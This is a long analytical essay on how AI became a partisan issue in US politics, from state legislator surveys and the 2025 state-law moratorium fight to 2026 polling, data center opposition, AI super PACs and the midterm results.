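Members of the House of Representatives formed an AI caucus in 2017, and senators formed one in 2019. Between 2019 and 2022, state legislators introduced nearly 150 bills on AI, and some won support from both parties in Republican, Democratic and closely divided states. AI had no policy subsystem of its own at the time. No committee or lobby had an established claim to it, neither party had given its supporters a position on it, and people disagreed about what the problem was.

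Most early laws also required little. Of the 19 AI measures that states enacted in those four years, only six imposed rules, while most set up study commissions, encouraged the industry or built up government expertise.

### A survey of state legislators

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked why legislators cooperated in this period and what might end that cooperation. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Those who replied were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

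| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support legislation on data privacy | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: online recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating jobs | 30% | 18% | 12 |
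| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans replied, so the margin of error on each gap is roughly 17 points. The gaps on formal regulation, policing and weapons are therefore real, at least among legislators like these. The small gaps are weaker evidence of agreement, because a sample this size could easily miss a true gap of 10 or 15 points.

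Of the legislators, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no clear difference between the parties. Jacobson and colleagues also looked for patterns in the answers of 91 legislators who had completed all 12 questions. The main division was between legislators who put innovation first and those who put ethics and regulation first. It accounted for more than half of the variation in answers and had little relation to party. A second dimension, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation, was more closely related to party.

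### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues name four factors that can make an AI bill partisan: how its supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy subsystem the bill ends up in. They examined these factors using votes and testimony on five state laws, grouped into four cases.

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
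| Idaho 2019 | Public access to documents about software that assesses defendants | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019 | Notice and consent before AI reviews a job applicant's video interview | Broad support in both parties |
| Illinois 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from employers who let AI alone decide who gets an in-person interview | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021 | Insurers must test their pricing for discrimination | Party line |
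| Colorado 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and public schools | Republicans divided |

The Idaho law shows most clearly how a bill can lose its partisan features. Some courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. Bail reformers hoped this software would let judges release more people without cash bail, in which case bail bond insurers would lose much of their business. Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill to regulate the software. Jeff Clayton, who ran the insurers' trade group, the American Bail Coalition, was central to drafting it.

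The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. At a House committee hearing in February 2019, supporters argued that the software would bring racial bias into release decisions. Representative Hartgen replied that it did not use race or nationality. Mark Manweiler, speaking for Idaho's criminal defense lawyers, opposed the bill because he said cash bail was already unfair to the poor and the bill would delay reform over a theoretical problem. Legislators also doubted that anyone could prove software unbiased.

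Chaney and Clayton then changed their argument. Chaney said that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Clayton urged the committee to require openness whether or not it could do anything about racial bias. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The example interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. The committee narrowly approved the bill. Chaney agreed to amendments that removed the requirement to prove the software unbiased, and the legislature passed the rest unanimously. Under the law, companies could not cite trade secrets to withhold their documents.

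By the end, the bill addressed secrecy instead of race, required disclosure instead of proof, and looked more like a rule about government software than a criminal justice measure. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, which means placing a bill in whichever policy field is least divided. Chaney kept the bill in the same committee and changed its subject, whereas opponents of nuclear power took their dispute to another institution when they moved from licensing hearings to ballot initiatives.

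The unanimous vote is only limited evidence of cooperation between the parties. Republicans dominated Idaho's legislature, so Chaney mainly had to persuade other Republicans. He also had the help of an established industry that stood to lose from the technology. The compromise removed the protection against bias that the bill's supporters had first argued for.

### Illinois and Colorado

In Illinois, the 2019 bill passed its House committee without debate, and the Chamber of Commerce registered its support. Two years later, some Republicans objected to a bill to have employers report applicants' race, even though it had no penalties. Representative Wheeler, a Republican who supported the bill, described it as "dipping our toe in the water."

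Colorado offers the closest comparison because it considered two bills a year apart, one on insurance in 2021 and one on facial recognition in 2022. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the insurance bill. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes. No academic testified, and Republicans voted against the bill. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and the only witnesses against it were a representative of the security industry's trade group and a woman from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Some outspoken opponents of the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill, although it was stricter.

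Jacobson and colleagues think the academics helped, and that covering schools as well as police kept the bill from becoming another fight about crime. Both explanations seem plausible, but the two bills also had different targets. The 2022 bill restricted government agencies, while the 2021 bill restricted private companies, and Republicans often find restrictions on government easier to support. With only two bills to compare, it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most.

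The early agreement may also have been shallow. Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it cost employers little and implied that using AI in hiring was acceptable. Democrats could accept it as a first step toward stricter rules. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, warned that notice alone might help employers justify continuing to use systems that discriminate. These motives conflict once someone proposes stricter rules, which happened in Illinois in 2021.

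The study covers only bills that became law. It leaves out any that failed because the parties disagreed, so it may overstate how well they cooperated. Its evidence ends in 2022, and Jacobson and colleagues believe that cooperation has since become harder because developers lobby in a more coordinated way and legislators propose stronger rules. That is a reasonable reading of later events, but they do not test it with their data.

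### Beliefs about who loses from AI

In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT and while Joe Biden was president, YouGov surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three other political scientists. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that many respondents already saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers. The final version of the paper appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2026, more than two years after the survey.

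The survey asked whether AI would replace workers or make their skills more useful, and what it would do to wages, hiring and prices. Borwein and colleagues then used latent class analysis, a method that looks for hidden groups of people who tend to give similar combinations of answers. An invented example shows the idea. Suppose half the public is worried and half is hopeful. In the worried half, 80% expect AI to replace workers and 80% expect it to lower wages. In the hopeful half, 20% expect each. If the two answers are unrelated within each half, the share of the public expecting both is:

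0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34%

Half the public gives each answer, so only 25% would give both if there were no hidden groups and the answers were unrelated. The method uses such differences to estimate how large the groups are and what the people in each believe.

*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four groups that Borwein and colleagues found. Substituters expected AI to replace workers, and Complementers expected it to make workers more capable. Skeptics doubted its promised effects, and Uncertains did not know what to expect. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) reports that Substituters were the slightly larger of the two groups with firm views.

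These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Substituters were more likely to favor taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* found that Complementers preferred retraining programs and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay someone loses by having to take a lower-paid job. In the United States, Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic.

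The paper's abstract describes these beliefs as "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines", but a single survey can't show whether a partisan gap is growing. The groups are also far from a cleavage in Bartolini and Mair's sense, since nobody calls himself a Substituter and no organization represents them. Magistro now has funding for four more surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, which could show whether the link with party lasts.

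### AI compared with globalization

In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, the same team (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues) also tested whether people react to AI as they do to globalization. They wrote 81 scenarios in which either AI or offshoring, moving work abroad, changed prices and the number of jobs. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones and eliminated a quarter of factory jobs, but increased data science jobs by 25%. Each participant judged four scenarios chosen at random, all about AI or all about offshoring.

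Changes in prices affected people's answers at least as much as changes in jobs did. People, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. So the backlash against globalization may not simply repeat itself with AI, particularly if AI makes goods cheaper. The comparison is less reassuring if people lose jobs and prices don't fall.

The researchers published more of their results in *The Coming AI Backlash* (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2025). Participants rated possible government responses from 1 to 5. Retraining averaged about 4, and regulation came second with support from both parties. Restrictions on immigration averaged 3.4 overall but 4.0 among Republicans, who rated them highest. The article also cites a study by the political scientist Nicole Wu, in which reading that robots threatened jobs made Republicans more hostile to immigrants and turned Democrats against trade. As with industrial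 robots, anger about AI and jobs could benefit politicians who campaign on other issues.

### The parties' voters meet at 50%

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021, but the difference had nearly disappeared by 2025. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50%. The gap between the parties shrank from about 13 points in 2023 to 1, which is within sampling error.

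Some of this change may be a response to Trump, who returned to office in January 2025 and promoted the AI industry. His support gave Republicans a reason to become more comfortable with AI and Democrats a reason to become less so. But his return cannot explain the first part of the change, since 15 points of the 20-point rise among Democrats came between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, under a Democratic president. If the trends had continued after June 2025, a gap would have opened in the other direction, so equal shares in one survey are not evidence of stable agreement.

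Although equally concerned about AI, Republicans and Democrats also differed in which governments they trusted to regulate it. In a March 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Many people were probably judging the Trump administration as much as the country's ability to regulate AI.

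### From Biden's order to the 99 to 1 vote

In January 2025, Trump repealed Biden's main executive order on AI, the first clear reversal of federal AI policy. The 2023 order had, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. Congress had never put those requirements into law, so Trump could remove them without a vote, much as presidents have repeatedly undone each other's climate rules. At a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The administration later renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

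The larger dispute was over whether states could regulate AI. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed that Congress bar them from doing so for ten years. The House put such a moratorium into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) estimated that it would have halted more than 1,000 state bills. Cruz's Senate version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband.

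Supporters of the moratorium said companies could not compete with China while following fifty sets of rules. Microsoft, Meta, and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks wanted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a way to stop Democratic states from passing broad AI laws.

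Seventeen Republican governors, a majority of the party's governors, wrote to congressional leaders on June 27 to oppose the moratorium. They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but refused to support a measure that they said took away states' power to protect their citizens. They cited as existing protections Arkansas laws against sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah law that makes companies disclose when someone is dealing with AI. Forty state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium.

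Cruz negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws that protect children and performers. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on June 30 and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision. Early the next morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Republicans were less united than that vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision after the compromise collapsed, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. He said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Trump had not taken a public position, so Republican senators could vote against the moratorium without openly defying him. The seventeen governors' letter and the failed negotiations are better evidence of the party's split than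 the final count.

The two sides also connected AI with different older disputes, much as subsystem shopping would predict. Cruz blamed the defeat partly on "radical left-wing groups" that wanted state laws to require "woke AI." Blackburn talked about children, musicians and broadcasters. Republican legislators may be more willing to have Congress preempt state laws when they think of Colorado's rules on discrimination than when they think of sexual images of children.

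### Trump's order against state AI laws

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill. Democrats and several Republican legislators and governors objected. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called it "a terrible provision." On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defense bill was not the best place for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

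Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. Trump singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force AI systems to give false answers.

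The order could affect AI safety policy even though it never mentions catastrophic risks, because laws on safety testing and incident reporting work largely by making companies disclose what they know. The order's list of state laws had to include any that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

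Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI rules. This time he exempted state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI. Those exemptions addressed some Republican objections, but they applied only to the proposed law, not to the task force.

Republicans continued to disagree about preemption after the order. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who was proposing an AI bill of rights for his state, had pointed out days earlier that an executive order cannot preempt state laws. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, preferred an alternative that would protect children. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that Sacks was misleading the president about preemption, according to *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). These critics came from different parts of the party, and some had clashed on other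 issues. LexisNexis (2025) counted 40 states that had enacted AI measures that year, so Republican states also had laws to defend.

Democrats were more united. They broadly supported more regulation, according to Michigan Public (2025), and Senator Amy Klobuchar called the order "dangerous, and most likely illegal." Several Republicans who had spoken out against a moratorium, including Hawley, Senator Ron Johnson and Representatives Chip Roy and Thomas Massie, said nothing about the order at first, as Power 107 reported in *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails*. Their silence suggests that opposing preemption became harder for Republicans in Congress once Trump had formally backed it, though it does not mean they had changed their minds. Governors were freer to object because they had their own laws and voters to protect.

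## AI in 2026: opinion polls, data centers and the midterm elections

In June 2025, Anderson and Bishop found that nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By autumn 2026, voters in the two parties still agreed on some questions about AI but clearly disagreed on others. AI had also become an election issue, largely because of data centers, the buildings that house its computers.

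### The partisan gap depends on the question

The table lists ten poll questions from the smallest partisan gap to the largest. Some come from a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026); *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September; and a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, described in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*. The rest come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

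| View | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | Wisconsin | 84% | 85% | 1 |
| Safety should come before innovation in AI | *Trump and AI*, September | 73% | 80% | 7 |
| Government should review the most advanced models before wide release | AI Policy Institute | 64% | 76% | 12 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Annenberg, June–July | 54% | 69% | 15 |
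| AI is bad for society | ABC News, October | 47% | 63% | 16 |
| High risk that AI leads to human extinction | ABC News, October | 24% | 40% | 16 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July | 58% | 80% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 29% | 53% | 24 |
| High risk that AI increases inequality | ABC News, October | 36% | 66% | 30 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI*, September | 18% | 86% | 68 |

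Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to call AI at least somewhat risky, but Democrats were much more likely to call its risks very serious. This difference in how serious they consider the risks could matter in elections, since people who are only slightly worried about an issue seldom base their vote on it.

Majorities of both parties wanted the government to do more. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

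Agreement on regulation was weaker than those majorities suggest. The gap between the parties was 22 points on whether the government has done too little, and 15 points on data centers in the same survey. Neither gap is small, but if about 450 people from each party took part, each has a margin of error of about 8 points after weighting, so it is not certain which is larger.

As in 2025, some of the disagreement about regulation probably reflects opinions of Donald Trump's administration, since people who think the government has done too little are criticizing those in charge. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that in February, Democrats were more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Partisan gaps were smaller on questions that don't ask people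 to judge the government, such as whether safety should come before innovation.

The partisan gap also widened when a question touched on an older dispute. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and eliminate many jobs, but the parties were 30 points apart on inequality, which divided them long before AI did. Kahan and colleagues found a similar widening when they linked the Zika virus to climate change or immigration.

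Opinion of AI companies has begun to divide by party as well. Axios and the Harris Poll score well-known companies' reputations each year. In 2024 OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and in 2026 it scored 12 points higher. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. These gaps are differences between average scores, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table, which are differences between shares of voters. For Anthropic, which had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, the gap was 1 point. Such a small gap is surprising if people simply adopt the president's view of a company, but many may not have heard about the dispute.

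People's use of AI is less closely linked to party. Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they use it at work, but Bloom and Makridis found no gap after controlling for education.

Nearly all of this evidence is American. In Battiston and colleagues' 2024 experiment, ideology made little difference to how people in the United States, Germany and Italy reacted to arguments about AI, but most of the events in this section happened after that experiment.

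### Which party voters trust on AI

Three national polls in September and October 2026 asked which party would handle AI better, and their results differed. The results come from Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) and Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

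| Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, September | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Navigator, October | 23% | 32% | 44% |

The 2-point Republican lead is within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in that poll on which Democrats were not ahead. But in the Quinnipiac poll, Democrats led by 13 points on AI and by 6 on the economy. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also reported a significant Democratic advantage in September.

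Part of the difference comes from how easily people could decline to choose. When a poll offers only two parties, people without a view may name the one they usually vote for, or guess. In the Navigator poll, 44% said they trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Voters had also told NBC News in March that they trusted neither party on AI, according to The Washington Times (2026), so by Egan's standard neither party owned the issue.

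On data centers, by contrast, nearly half of Americans in October named Republicans as the party most eager to build them, up from 38% in January, and 44% named Democrats as the party that would stop local projects, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). These answers show which party people associate with each position, in Walgrave and colleagues' sense, and not necessarily which party they trust.

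### How data center opposition grew

Three pollsters repeated a question about local data centers during the year, and all three found a large rise in opposition. The earliest figure is from Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*.

| Pollster | Where the data center would be | Opposed at first | Opposed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | In or near the community | 42% (December 2025) | 63% (2026) |
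| Politico | Within three miles of home | 28% (January) | 50% (October) |
| Annenberg | In the area | 49% (February–March) | 61% (June–July) |

Pollsters report different levels of opposition because they ask different questions. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 71% were opposed in a March Gallup survey, while Annenberg found only 49% at about the same time. Nearly everyone in the Gallup survey took a side, whereas Annenberg recorded people who neither supported nor opposed a project, a group that made up a quarter of its summer sample. Comparing one pollster's figure with a later figure from another could therefore suggest a change that never happened. But opposition rose in three separate series, which is good evidence that the rise is real.

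In the same survey, 53% of Americans opposed nuclear reactors, fewer than opposed data centers. Campaigners had argued about nuclear power for half a century, whereas few people outside the industry had an opinion on data centers a few years earlier.

The complaints about data centers were mostly practical. Residents worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, and many resented the tax breaks states gave developers. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, and the research group Good Jobs First expects this to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effects on the environment also rose over the year.

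Opposition to data centers is partly separate from dislike of AI. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to data centers rose by 12 points, while the shares of people who expected AI to harm the country and who wanted more regulation hardly changed. Among heavy users of AI, 29% expected its effects on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who never used it. Yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, almost as many as the 64% of nonusers. A campaign against data centers can therefore recruit people who like AI, but they may not support AI safety policy.

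Not all of these opponents want to stop construction. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a poll of 2,202 registered voters in July. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports that 71% wanted stronger rules or limits on construction. That figure combines the 42% who chose a statement that data centers are beneficial but need stronger rules and the 29% who said communities should limit construction. Another 14% said communities should support data centers.

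### Democrats moved faster

Opinion of data centers became both more negative and more polarized between January and July, according to *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026). Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, opposition to a data center within three miles rose from 33% to 53% (BTW Media). In July, 33% of Trump voters were opposed (*Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*, Washington Examiner).

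The gap in support for data centers between Harris and Trump voters grew only from 9 points to 12, as support fell from 36% to 22% among Harris voters and from 45% to 34% among Trump voters. Many Trump voters seem to have moved from support to indecision, while more Harris voters became firm opponents.

Democrats may have been reacting to Trump, who championed data centers. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reported early in 2026 that people's views shifted noticeably when pollsters linked data centers to him. Such a reaction would be the reverse of what Merkley and Stecula found on climate change, where Republicans reacted against Democratic politicians.

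Education may also explain part of the gap between the parties. College graduates have leaned Democratic in recent elections, and in the Emerson poll, opposition was highest among people with postgraduate degrees, at 79%, up from 52% in December. To test this explanation, pollsters would have to compare Republicans and Democrats with the same education.

Support for pausing data centers crossed party lines. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, approved a one-year statewide moratorium on new projects. Texas, under a Republican governor, also paused permits for large data centers. In Michigan, the Republican candidate for Senate, Mike Rogers, said in August that he supported a pause. The committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns warned the industry that month that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio could lose his seat over data centers. In September, Trump's pollster told Republican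 candidates to stress the conditions they would put on development, according to Isenstadt (2026) in *Scoop*.

### Trump's statements and Republican opinion

Trump supported data centers throughout the year but gradually offered more to the people living near them. In March he announced voluntary agreements in which technology companies promised to supply their own electricity. In August he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor," according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Two weeks before the election, he encouraged developers to pay nearby communities a "dividend."

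Trump was more dismissive of AI risk. In September, after leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said slowing down would help China. On September 29 he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. He also signed an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence," and in early October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

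These statements were clear party cues, and Republicans did become more favorable to AI at about the same time. In Navigator's polls, the share of Republicans who viewed AI favorably minus the share who viewed it unfavorably rose from −1 in September to +15 in early October. The error on such a difference is larger than on a single share. If *f* is the favorable share, *u* the unfavorable share and *n* the number of people who answered:

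variance of net favorability = [*f* + *u* − (*f* − *u*)²]/*n*

With 400 Republicans in each survey, the margin of error on the change would be about 13 points before weighting, so the 16-point rise is barely outside it. Net favorability also rose by 10 points among all Americans, from −9 to +1, and by 22 points among men aged 55 and over. Among Republicans, it had been +17 in December 2025. In the survey, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the renaming. Republicans may have been following Trump or recovering from a month of alarming news.

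Opinion on the pace of AI offers somewhat better evidence that Republicans followed Trump. At the end of May, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said it was developing too fast, a gap of roughly 25 points, compared with 5 in May. The national figure in October was 64%, close to the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February. If the questions measured the same thing, the parties moved apart while national opinion barely changed. But the pollsters worded their questions differently, and nobody seems to have asked the same question both before and after Trump's remarks.

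Support for data centers among Trump's voters fell by 11 points in the first half of the year, while he was promoting their construction. In an October CNBC poll, reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation. Another 27% wanted a pause. But only 29% of the same people would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one. Among all Republicans and people who lean Republican, 24% would support one, compared with 4% of Democrats.

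Even strong Trump supporters thus agreed with him on developing AI but not on building data centers near them. Most people have no direct experience of advanced AI, so they depend on others to tell them how dangerous it is, but they can see from their own bills whether they are paying more for electricity. The split in opinion fits Tappin's finding that the effect of party cues varies widely by issue. It also resembles the reaction in 2021, when Trump's supporters booed his advice on vaccines.

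### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same day.

The measures were mostly local. They were on the ballot in thirteen states, and many concerned zoning rules or amendments to city charters. In Ohio a campaign group called Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments against large data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Several won more than 70% of the vote, which would be hard without support from both parties. In a town with equal numbers of Republican and Democratic voters, even if every Democrat voted yes, 40% of Republicans would have to join them:

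0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The country as a whole would have voted less one-sidedly than 40 wins out of 41 suggests, because campaigners, like the opponents of fluoridation, could most easily get a question onto the ballot where they already had support. National polls in the autumn are a better guide to the average community. Half or more of those surveyed opposed a nearby data center.

Candidates who opposed data centers also won statewide offices. Democrats who had taken a hard line on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Georgia, Democrats also won a majority on the five-member commission that regulates utilities by gaining a third seat. They had won the first two in 2025 special elections, when data centers'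 effect on power bills was already an issue. Those commission elections may be the clearest sign that voters cared about the issue, since the commission mainly decides what utilities can charge.

Democrats campaigned on data centers far more than Republicans did. Of the 579 ads about data centers that ran in close races for the House, Senate and governorships, nearly all were negative, and almost 80% came from Democrats. According to Newsweek, Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers.

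They had a good reason to run those ads. In Politico's October poll, 47% of people said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, but only 36% said this of a Republican. Party made little difference for candidates who supported one, as 41% said they would be less likely to vote for such a Republican and 39% for such a Democrat. People often misjudge what would change their vote, so these figures are better evidence of how they view the issue than of how they voted.

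### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of these super PACs belonged to one of two networks.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, an aim Congress rejected in 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

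The AI companies disagree with one another, and both networks tried to have allies in whichever party won. As long as they keep doing so, a politician from either party can take either position on AI safety and still hope for funding. In the climate dispute, by contrast, each side's groups and donors came to favor one party.

The most expensive fight was within one party, in the June Democratic primary for the House seat in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One candidate, state Assemblymember Alex Bores, had helped write the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Their combined spending on the race was roughly 29% of the $79 million total.

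Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could tell other legislators that sponsoring AI safety laws would bring expensive opposition. But the industry's money did not produce a winner who rejected AI safety, because Lasher had also campaigned on it. Public First's larger spending did not win Bores the nomination either. It is hard to say what the money achieved without knowing how the vote would have gone if neither network had spent anything. The primary is also not evidence about the partisan gap, because all the candidates were Democrats.

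In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, so many of the winners it backed did not need its help, according to WIRED. Its largest effort in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. Leading the Future started with about $100 million in August 2025 and had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

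### Did AI decide races?

Newsweek argued the day after the election that the members of Congress who had supported AI most strongly were the most likely to lose. Its AI Policy Scorecard rates each member from 1, an AI skeptic, to 5, an AI booster, based on votes and public statements. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 (87%) were boosters. Newsweek also said that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent," had booster scores. Two of five is 40%, and the figure is 60% only if it includes Graham, whom Newsweek counted because of her campaign donations rather than her score.

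The more serious problem is that Newsweek did not report how many of the Republicans who *won* were boosters. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 200 House Republicans kept their seats, and 174 of them (87%) were also boosters. The shares who lost would then be:

boosters: 13 / (13 + 174) = 7.0%

others: 2 / (2 + 26) = 7.1%

Supporting AI would have made no difference. If only 100 of the 200 winners were boosters, the shares would be 11.5% and 2.0%, and Newsweek's claim would look plausible. Its article doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Even the second result could be misleading if boosters represented more competitive districts.

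There are other possible explanations for the Republicans' losses. In late September 51% of voters told Quinnipiac that they wanted a Democratic House and 39% a Republican one, and only 34% approved of Trump's performance as president. Voters were also concerned about the cost of living and corruption. Ruddock, who thinks data centers mattered, cautions that a single issue seldom decides a statewide or national campaign. Less than two weeks before the election, 46% of Americans did not know where their own House candidate stood on data centers.

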